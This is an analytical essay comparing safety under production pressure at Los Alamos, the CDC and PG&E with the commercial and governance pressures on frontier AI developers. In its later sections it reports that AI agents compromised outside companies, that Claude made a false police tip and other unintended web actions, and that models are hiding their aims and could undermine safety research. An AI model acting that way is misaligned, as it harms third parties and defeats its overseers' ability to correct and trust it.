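The federal government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, including the land, the buildings and the plutonium, but a contractor runs the site and hires most of the staff. The University of California was the contractor from 1943 until 2006, when a for-profit partnership between the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and other companies took over. Triad National Security replaced that partnership in 2018. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent branch of the Energy Department, supervises the contractor.

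The government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a yearly fee that depends on how officials grade its work, so an extra safety engineer costs the contractor almost nothing, but a missed production target can reduce that fee. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government also covers its contractors' liability to the public after a nuclear accident. These contractors are in roughly the same position as the protected owner in the earlier reactor example, who took the dangerous shortcut only when somebody else paid for most of a disaster.

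The NRC, which can shut down a commercial reactor, has no authority over the weapons laboratories. The Energy Department writes most of their nuclear safety rules and enforces them itself. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a slide presentation by a Department official, quotes the law describing the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites. In *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026), the Department criticized its own contractor for leaving sealed radioactive sources out of the inventory when classifying Los Alamos buildings by hazard. Such a letter is a warning and carries no fine.

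Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because it doubted that the Department of Energy was protecting workers and the public well enough. The Board has five seats and a technical staff, some of whom are stationed at the Department's sites. It can investigate and recommend, but it has no regulatory authority and the Department doesn't have to follow its advice, according to the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor. The Department has refused before, for example when the Board recommended safety improvements at a South Carolina plant that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In 1995, a federal advisory committee proposed that outside regulators take over nuclear safety at the Department's sites. The Department tried outside regulation at a few sites and then dropped it.

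### Los Alamos stops its plutonium work

Criticality safety means preventing an accidental chain reaction. A small piece of plutonium is safe in this respect because most of the neutrons it releases escape. If workers put enough pieces close together, or surround them with water, more of the neutrons split other atoms. The resulting burst of radiation can kill anyone standing nearby, though it doesn't cause a nuclear explosion. Such bursts killed three people at Los Alamos between 1945 and 1958.

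In August 2011, technicians in the laboratory's plutonium building lined up eight plutonium rods, much too close together, to photograph them. Nothing happened, but officials privately considered this the building's most dangerous nuclear incident in years, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*. Nearly all the engineers responsible for criticality safety then quit, frustrated by sloppy work and by managers who they thought cared more about profit than safety.

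The Board's staff reviewed the same program in May 2013 and were also alarmed, which makes it less likely that the people who resigned in anger were exaggerating. The DNFSB (2013) told the Energy Secretary that the laboratory was breaking federal requirements and industry standards in significant ways. Some of the problems were long-standing, which the Board took as a sign of flaws in both federal oversight and the contractor's checks on itself.

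The laboratory's director halted the work on June 27, 2013 (Department of Energy, *TA-55 Conduct of Operations and Criticality Safety Programmatic Pause*, 2013). A year later, about two-thirds of it had resumed, with no clear timetable for the rest (Jacobson, *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations*, 2014). Three years after the halt, the last planned operations were still waiting for a readiness review, according to a trade report reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog.

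Problems continued after the restart. The Las Vegas Review-Journal counted more than 40 reports over 11 years in which government overseers, outside experts and the laboratory's own employees criticized its plutonium safety. Workers were still breaking the rules for handling plutonium in 2016. In an internal memo, the laboratory's managers attacked the critics and assured employees that the plutonium building was safe (Bryan, 2017, in *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab*).

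Insulation probably made the long halt possible. A company that sold plutonium parts in a competitive market might not have survived three years without output, and its managers would have known this when deciding whether to stop. But the same protection may have helped the problems build up. The Los Alamos contractor kept recovering its costs during the halt, which PG&E could not do after 1988 when a reactor at Diablo Canyon was idle. The contractor therefore had much less reason to worry about the kind of neglect that leads to a shutdown.

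### The drum that burst

Los Alamos's next failure came on February 14, 2014, when a drum of its waste burst about 300 miles away in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Radioactive material leaked into the tunnels, and a little reached the surface. About twenty workers took in small amounts. The repository didn't accept waste again for about three years.

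The drum held nitrate salts, which feed a fire much as oxygen does. Workers at Los Alamos had soaked up the liquid in the waste with a wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral one, which would have been safe. Wheat can burn, so mixing it with the salts made the drum slowly heat up until it burst. Federal investigators concluded that the accident was preventable. They blamed the laboratory for failing to follow its waste permit and federal officials for failing to check the new packing procedure.

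Los Alamos also faced a deadline. After a wildfire came close to its stored waste in 2011, the laboratory promised the state, as a safety measure, that it would remove several thousand drums' worth by June 2014. The deadline may have encouraged people to hurry the packing, although a badly reviewed procedure could have produced the same mistake without one.

NNSA punished the contractor by paying it only about $6 million of a possible $63 million fee for that year. The government can therefore use fees to penalize carelessness, and a company that cares about profit should notice a loss of that size. But most penalties of this kind come after an accident, and this one came after the drum had burst.

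### Plutonium in a hurry

Since then, the pressure to produce has grown. A pit is the plutonium core that sets off a modern nuclear weapon, and Los Alamos is the only place in the country that can make one. A 2014 law required at least 10 pits for the stockpile in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2025). By October 2025 the laboratory had announced one. (NNSA won't give the true number because it is classified.)

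*NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior NNSA official asked Los Alamos for 60 plutonium pits a year by the end of 2028, with the ability to reach 100. The plan since 2018 had been 30 a year. A second factory, in South Carolina, won't be ready until about 2035.

Critics doubt that the hurry is necessary. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Arms Control Today, 2026) suggests that the existing pits are deteriorating slowly, and in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse NNSA of cutting safety corners to solve a problem that doesn't exist. Slow aging doesn't settle the argument, because officials also want pits for new warheads. Either way, the deadlines come from policy. No other pit maker is threatening to take the work, although the government that sets the deadlines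 does have nuclear-armed rivals.

In August 2025, NNSA's acting head set up a team to speed up pit production, with a charter that included reducing safety requirements and reconsidering criticality controls. The DNFSB (2026) says the agency called for "a culture of urgency and a production-focused mindset" in this high-hazard work. Reconsidering a control isn't reckless in itself, since a control can be excessive. But the Board asked for the team's draft plan by October 2025 and still didn't have it the following July.

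### The overseers in 2025 and 2026

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair retired and left it with two of the three members it needs (DNFSB OIG, 2025). In October the acting chair's term ended, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, 2025, in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). After a year without a quorum, the Board could no longer issue formal recommendations, which the Energy Secretary has to answer in public. It could offer only informal advice, according to a government audit cited by The Spokesman-Review. It still had one member in August 2026, and nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' account, blames both Democratic and Republican administrations for leaving seats empty.

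The Board's staff kept working, but in the first half of 2026 the Energy Department explicitly refused eight of their requests for information or access. The Board called its access problems the most serious in its history. Its staff could no longer join a regular call in which the weapons sites share safety lessons. They also couldn't see the expert reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. NNSA stopped cooperating with a check on the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives while it considered whether the check was within the Board's powers. In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on similar restrictions in Nevada.

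The Board said the Department had cooperated fully for most of the previous thirty years. The Board's legal powers had always been weak, so this cooperation must have depended largely on the Department's goodwill.

The Department's own inspectors are also stretched. DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) says that the NNSA office at the laboratory had about 75 percent of its planned staff and that more departures were expected. The staffing plan predated the faster pace of work. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an audit of cuts to the agency's federal workforce, says that NNSA as a whole has its largest workload since the Cold War. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the agency has lost more people than it gained in its recent hiring drive.

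It is harder to tell whether the plutonium work has become more dangerous, because the recent incidents are too few to show a trend. In June 2026, a fire broke out in a glove box, the sealed cabinet in which staff handle plutonium. It was the fourth preventable one since 2023, and most of the building's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression they are supposed to have (Horwath, 2026, in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). In May, workers doing a training exercise found a glove box with 6.62 liters of containers where the limit was 6.6, and one container 29 percent over its own limit. Inspections had missed this for about two months. The risk was in the lowest category, and the workers showed the sort of alertness an HRO tries to teach.

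### Rewriting the rules

The Department has been loosening its own requirements at the same time. It reviewed about 80 internal orders under an effort first called Project Velocity and announced the first results in August 2026. Two members of Congress counted 46 revised directives and four canceled ones, while Exchange Monitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) puts the total at about 58.

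There is a reasonable case for cutting rules at government laboratories. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group in California, the directors of two weapons laboratories argue that officials usually add rules after an incident and then find them almost impossible to remove. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) adds that independent reviews have criticized the tangle of directives for more than thirty years, and promises to keep rigorous safety standards. Under price regulation, airlines overhauled engines more often than necessary, and a government laboratory could easily have developed similar habits.

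Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the Department, asked its inspector general to investigate. In their letter, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they complain that the changes weaken safety protections and end standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. They also ask whether contractors helped write the new rules. The reporting complaint seems the most serious, because anyone checking whether the other changes did harm will need the incident and injury figures.

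The Department can change its orders without asking the public. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that the Department had cut more than 750 pages from the orders for a program of experimental reactors and shared the new versions with the companies before publishing them. The president wanted three of these reactors running by July 4, 2026. The cuts removed a requirement that a named engineer take charge of each critical safety system. A spokesperson told AIP, which publishes science policy news, that the new orders removed only redundant paperwork and didn't loosen safety. The changes show how quickly a body that both operates and regulates reactors can change its standards to meet a deadline, though these rules cover the new reactors and not the weapons laboratories.

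In January 2026 the Energy Secretary also ended the Department's use of a principle that applied much more widely, that operators should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable and not just under the legal limit (Camacho, 2026, in *DOE kills radiation safety standard*). Some specialists had long thought the principle overused, but it gave managers a reason to spend money on safety beyond the legal minimum. That reason is easy to lose when production is urgent.

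### Is private industry any safer?

Accident rates can't settle this question for plutonium, because no private company makes pits. The Department's contractors generally report fewer injuries per worker than American industry as a whole, but many of their employees work at desks. Injury rates also mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, so a laboratory could have a low rate while storing its plutonium badly.

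Criticality accidents are more relevant. A history that Los Alamos published in 2000 lists 22 at plants that process nuclear material, in the Soviet Union and Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan. Twenty happened at government sites and two at private ones. These counts don't show which kind of site was safer, because nobody has a good estimate of how much work each did. Governments did most of it, often in the 1950s and 1960s, when people understood the danger less well. One of the private accidents killed two workers in 1999 at JCO, a Japanese fuel company that had been cutting costs to keep up with foreign competitors. Staff there had been mixing uranium in steel buckets to save time.

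### Live anthrax at the CDC

Public laboratories have made serious mistakes even without a production target. In June 2014 a high-security laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them. Staff waited a day, saw nothing growing, and sent the material to other CDC laboratories that weren't equipped for live anthrax. About a week later someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. The CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of employees, and none became ill.

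The CDC's own investigators mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists. The staff had adapted a method meant for other bacteria, which are easier to kill, and had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done. That summer the agency's leaders also learned that another CDC laboratory had accidentally sent out a sample containing a deadly bird flu virus. The recipients had noticed the virus about six weeks earlier.

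Neither a lack of money nor a deadline seems to explain the CDC's mistakes. A written plan takes a few hours to prepare, and the CDC could surely have produced one. The CDC also helps run the federal program that licenses other laboratories to handle anthrax, so it knew the rules as well as anybody. Its staff seem to have become used to working with something dangerous, which can happen under any owner. The published data seem too poor to show whether private laboratories make such mistakes more or less often.

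### PG&E's pipes

Unlike a laboratory, PG&E could lose money if it spent too much. On September 9, 2010, one of its large gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents, traced the rupture to a section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956 with a visibly bad weld. The company's records listed that section as seamless. PG&E had relied on an inspection method that could detect corrosion but not a defective seam. The NTSB also blamed California's utility commission for failing to notice how poor the company's inspection program was, and state and federal regulators for exempting old pipelines from pressure tests.

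The commission then hired an accounting firm, Overland Consulting, to examine the spending. Overland found that between 1997 and 2010 PG&E spent about $40 million less on operating and maintaining its gas transmission system than the commission had included in customers' bills. From 1999 to 2010 the gas transmission business also collected about $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorized profit.

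Cost-of-service regulation doesn't force a monopoly utility to spend the money approved for safety work. The commission sets prices years ahead, based on what the company expects to spend. If it approves $30 million for inspections over three years and PG&E spends $24 million, shareholders keep the other $6 million, at least until the commission next reviews prices.

The missing $40 million did not necessarily cause the explosion. The bad weld was 54 years old, and PG&E might have spent the money on more inspections of the kind that couldn't detect the flaw. The better evidence of neglect is that the company did not know what pipe it had in the ground. A jury convicted PG&E in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety laws and obstructing the investigation.

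### The Camp Fire

On November 8, 2018, a worn iron hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower in the mountains of Northern California and dropped a live wire. The fire that followed killed 85 people and burned down most of the town of Paradise. The line was nearly a century old. The commission's safety staff found that nobody had climbed that tower to inspect it since at least 2001, and the local district attorney found that PG&E's inspections had become less frequent and less thorough. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

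A federal judge supervising PG&E after its pipeline conviction complained that it had paid out $4.5 billion in dividends while falling behind on clearing trees near its lines. He barred further dividends until it caught up. Trees didn't cause the Camp Fire, so his figures are evidence about the company's general priorities, not about the hook that failed.

PG&E's shareholders had a lot to lose from fires, because California law makes a utility pay for property damage from fires that its equipment starts, even when it wasn't negligent. PG&E went bankrupt in January 2019 facing some $30 billion in claims. In theory, an owner that can charge customers for precautions but has to pay for accidents itself should be very careful. One possible reason PG&E wasn't is that it expected to pass the cost of fires on to customers. The commission showed in late 2017 that it might refuse, when it turned down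 such a request from San Diego Gas & Electric, but by then the hook had been wearing away for decades. Another possible reason is that the people at PG&E who were thinking about liabilities of that size never learned that the hook was dangerous.

San Diego Gas & Electric is also a monopoly with shareholders, regulated by the same commission. After its lines started destructive fires in 2007, it put up weather stations, strengthened its lines and began cutting off power in high winds. Its equipment caused no comparable fires for more than a decade. As monopolies, both companies could recover the cost of such measures, but San Diego Gas & Electric acted much sooner.

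### What replaced competition

At Los Alamos, the strongest pressure now comes from the mission, while the officials who are supposed to supervise the work have a tight budget. At PG&E, the pressure came from investors, who gained whenever the company spent less than its allowance. At Chernobyl in 1986, it came from the regional grid, which needed the plant's electricity, so the operators had to postpone a test for about nine hours. A less prepared night shift then ran the test, and the reactor exploded. The CDC is an exception, since its laboratory doesn't seem to have been under much pressure.

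Weak oversight appears in nearly all of these cases, partly because of hindsight. After an accident, investigators can usually find something an inspector missed, but weak inspection is rarely reported at plants that haven't had accidents. A better test would compare two parts of one organization that answer to different regulators.

PG&E provides a close but imperfect comparison. The company lost track of its gas pipes, yet it ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant for decades without a serious accident. The reactors and the pipes had the same shareholders and, for much of that time, the same kind of price regulation. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw the reactors, while a state commission with few staff oversaw thousands of miles of pipe. Oversight can't explain the whole difference, because a reactor is also a single site full of specialists, while a pipeline is buried and easy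 to forget. But protection from competitors can't explain the difference either, because the pipes had as much of it as the reactors did.

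## How exposed are frontier AI developers to rivals and investors?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, lack the captive customers and regulated prices that protected PG&E. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to many of the same customers, and a business can often switch from one company's model to another's within days. The technology also changes every few months, much faster than the technology on aircraft carriers.

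The developers do share one advantage with the organizations the Berkeley group studied, because they have a great deal of money.

### Rich, with most of it promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns another AI developer, had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

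Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which implies costs of about $15 billion. At that rate, $131 billion would have covered its costs for more than two years with no revenue.

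The prospectus also reports a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it does not reflect the kind of financial strain that might lead a company to cut safety spending. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting effect, mainly because notes convertible into shares rose in value with the company. By Mowshowitz's count, more cash came in than went out.

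Very little of this money is spare. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's future computing commitments at about $265.6 billion, twice the cash it had on hand. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, probably because he includes newer or less firm deals. If the company pays the smaller sum evenly over five years, computing will cost it about $145 million a day whether or not it is training a new model. By comparison, an idle reactor at Diablo Canyon cost PG&E about $2.4 million a day in 1990.

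This comparison slightly overstates the cost of stopping. An idle reactor can't be put to another use, but a developer that halts a training run can use the same computers to serve customers or test its existing model. In a month-long halt, the developer mainly loses time while its rivals keep going.

The other developers have also committed to growth. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune, and the building boom had left both Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Alphabet can pay for a lot of AI research with advertising revenue, so Google's AI division has something closer to a protected budget than a young company does. But that budget depends on managers who are trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, or stay ahead of them.

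Investors became nervous that fall. The Nasdaq Composite, which is heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, and Reuters reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Even so, Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17 percent above the offer price, while US indexes hit seven-month lows. Anthropic could still raise money easily. Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents the following year, so a long slump would be more dangerous for a developer that needed new investors to pay for computers it had already ordered.

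### How much rivals matter

Anthropic tells investors that its safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure, according to EconoTimes. In a 2026 petition for an international framework to slow AI development, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

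The employees who signed the petition work where the decisions are made, so their view deserves weight. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's language, and it is convenient for a company when its staff say that rivals leave it no choice. The petition is better evidence of what employees believe than of what would happen to a developer that slowed down.

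Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of what happens to a developer that falls behind. Customers had disliked several recent Claude models, and OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in three months, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. Yet Mowshowitz calls the growth "not good" and estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 percent on the news.

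Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A developer that falls behind is under pressure to speed up the part of its work that safety researchers find most worrying. That is unusual even among competitive industries. An airline, for example, can fall behind on ticket prices without having to redesign its aircraft.

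Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that competition has reversed the burden of proof at AI companies, as launch schedules did at NASA before *Challenger*. They say that anyone who wants to delay a release now has to show that it is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. This seems plausible, but they support it by analogy with three disasters. They acknowledge that these cases show how safety standards drift but can't show how often that drift ends in failure. Only one of the three, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, began with a company hurrying to match a rival's product.

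### Who can overrule Anthropic's shareholders?

Rivals can punish a developer for caution, and shareholders can too, by electing directors who promise faster growth. Anthropic has put some effort into preventing its shareholders from doing this.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If the directors delayed a model by three months for more tests and the share price fell, they could tell angry shareholders that the law requires them to consider the public as well.

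The law doesn't require directors to choose the delay, however. They could weigh the same interests and decide that humanity would benefit from getting the model sooner. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, so people whom an unsafe model might hurt can't bring such a suit unless they own enough stock. Anthropic thought this form of company wasn't enough. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it.

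Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares pay the Trust nothing but let it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

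Since the public offering, another special share has given the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If the founders vote together, the other shareholders can't elect any directors. An investment fund that wanted Anthropic to cut its safety staff could complain or sell its shares, but it couldn't take control of the company and impose the cuts, as private equity firms did at hospitals.

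Anthropic is quite strongly insulated from its investors, at least on paper, but this insulation protects the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that they will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees, who hold another special class of shares, can together overrule the Trust. Founders and employees also own ordinary shares, or hope to, and they lose money when the price falls. But many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, so a staff vote might well favor caution.

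By the spring of 2026, the Trust had appointed three of the six directors then on the board. Those three are not publicly known to have stopped a release or a training run, and it isn't obvious that they would. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post by a critic of the company, calls its governance weak and opaque, and says at least one director the Trust chose has shown no visible interest in extreme risks. A director with a long business career might be excellent at noticing false accounts but unable to judge whether a model is safe to train.

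Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to the public could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The offering set a record, so any discount was probably not large, but that may only be because investors bet that the duty would never cost them much.

### The foundation above OpenAI

OpenAI's controlling body did use its power. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had fired him then left.

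The board had the legal right to fire Altman but lost the dispute because the company's value lay mostly in employees who could leave. The dispute was more about trust in Altman than about any particular model, so it may not predict what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous release. But that board would probably face the same threat of resignations, especially if employees expected the delay to reduce the value of their shares.

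OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model. Under the agreement, the committee and the directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions, which is a stricter rule than Anthropic's duty to balance the two.

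The OpenAI Foundation is less detached from the business than Anthropic's trustees are. It received about 26 percent of the company, so its future grants depend on OpenAI's growth, and the two boards initially had mostly the same members. The attorneys general still provide an outside check, because they negotiated the terms and can object if OpenAI breaks them.

That check could weaken too. Fortune (2026) quoted one critic who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it stood in the way of a good stock price. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). It said then that it had made no final decision on timing, and *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that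 it saw benefits in staying private.

Google has no comparable body. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes. The founders could protect a cautious laboratory from other shareholders, but nothing requires them to.

### What investors were told about safety

Anthropic's SEC filing includes about 90 pages of risks. In it, the company tells prospective shareholders that people inside and outside Anthropic worry that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

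Some of the warnings are about oversight inside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore weaken the work meant to catch it. The filing also says that models have become better at hiding their aims, which may make it harder for the company to measure how closely their behavior matches what it intended.

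Anthropic deserves some credit for putting this in a document meant to sell shares, though disclosing risks also protects the company, because shareholders will find it harder to claim that nobody warned them if the price collapses after an accident. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing says little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety.

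If Mowshowitz is right about the second point, the omission matters. A company that expected to give up large profits for safety would want to tell new shareholders before they bought, because that would make a long pause much easier to defend. A buyer who has read only that safety is part of the brand may feel cheated when the company turns down $10 billion of revenue.

### Promises that depend on competitors

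A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Several of these policies have included provisions for what happens if a rival is less careful.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

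On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause altogether, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter essay. The new version introduced regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding. That month, the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The essay points out that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy, but the valuation rose so fast that the same would be true of almost any decision the company made. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because version 2.0 replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones, and it cut the score again to 1.7 in October 2025.

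OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

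The reasoning behind these clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if a rival's product does the same harm without them. This makes sense for misuse, since safeguards on model B do little to stop a criminal who can get instructions for a weapon from model A.

Relaxing protection because a rival is careless makes much less sense for accidents. Suppose two developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of a model this year. The chance that at least one does is about 2 percent. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, that chance falls to 1 percent, even though the other hasn't changed. The clauses don't clearly separate the two cases, so a developer could cite a rival's carelessness about one danger as a reason to relax protection against the other.

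Air traffic controllers applied the FAA's spacing rule regardless of what other countries did. A framework with an exception for rivals lets the least careful developer affect everybody's safeguards, which is close to what one would expect if high reliability depends on insulation from competition. Still, an honest exception may be better than an absolute promise that the company would break as soon as it became expensive. Of the three developers' commitments, Anthropic's promise to pause came closest to being absolute, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

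### Two times a developer stopped something

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents compromised at least two outside companies, and OpenAI paused some of its model training. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. Evidently, even a company in a close race can pause work. But the pause covered only parts of OpenAI's work on frontier models, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra soon afterward.

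Anthropic reported on October 9 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. The announcement came 17 days before it published its prospectus. That was a bad time for embarrassing news, although a company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons not to hide it.

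The suspension probably cost the company little money. Testing a model without internet access makes the tests less realistic, but customers can keep using the products and the company can keep training new models. OpenAI's pause is therefore better evidence that a developer will accept a commercial cost.

Both companies stopped after something had gone wrong outside the company. ABC News reports that one of Claude's unintended actions, a false tip to the Philadelphia police in a homicide investigation, dated from July 18, almost three months before the suspension. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing on suspicion alone. A developer that did the same would stop often, and most of the stops would be false alarms. Two well-publicized stops in one year may mean that the companies rarely needed to stop, or that they mostly kept going when they should have checked.

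Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 because he saw OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to build systems that may be impossible to control. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives."

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly supported Coxon. His support is useful evidence because he was staying at the company, whereas resignation statements usually come from people who are unusually unhappy. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10 percent. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on track to have one.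 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer.

The head of safety at a nuclear plant would be unlikely to say this about a running reactor. Hubinger's remark is a good sign about Anthropic in one way, because Weick and Sutcliffe's habits begin with a willingness to talk about failure, and an employee who can say such things in public isn't afraid of the boss. But the habits are supposed to lead to action. If senior staff think the risk is that high and the work continues at nearly full speed, either they lack the power to slow it or they believe that things would get worse if Anthropic alone slowed down.

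### Does safety win customers?

However, the market might reward the most careful developer, because businesses don't want a model that deletes their files or leaks their secrets. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful developer since it began, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

That growth is at least good evidence that a reputation for caution doesn't ruin a company. Caution may not have caused it, though, since Claude was also very good at writing software, and growth was slower in the third quarter, when customers preferred a rival's model. Nobody seems to have made the most useful comparison, which is whether customers leave after a safety failure when product quality stays the same.

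Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a reason to think the reply is half right. Markets punish a product that hurts its buyers but, as with reactors, do much less to prevent rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. A bank can see whether Claude makes mistakes in its spreadsheets, but it can't see whether Anthropic's next model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, a danger that wouldn't affect the bank's spreadsheets anyway.

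A disaster at one company would also hurt the others. Suppose one of four equal developers had an accident as frightening as Three Mile Island, and customers and governments turned against the whole industry, so that each developer lost $50 billion. The careless developer would bear only $50 billion of the $200 billion in losses it caused. Trout counts this shared reputation among the problems that lead developers to spend too little on safety.

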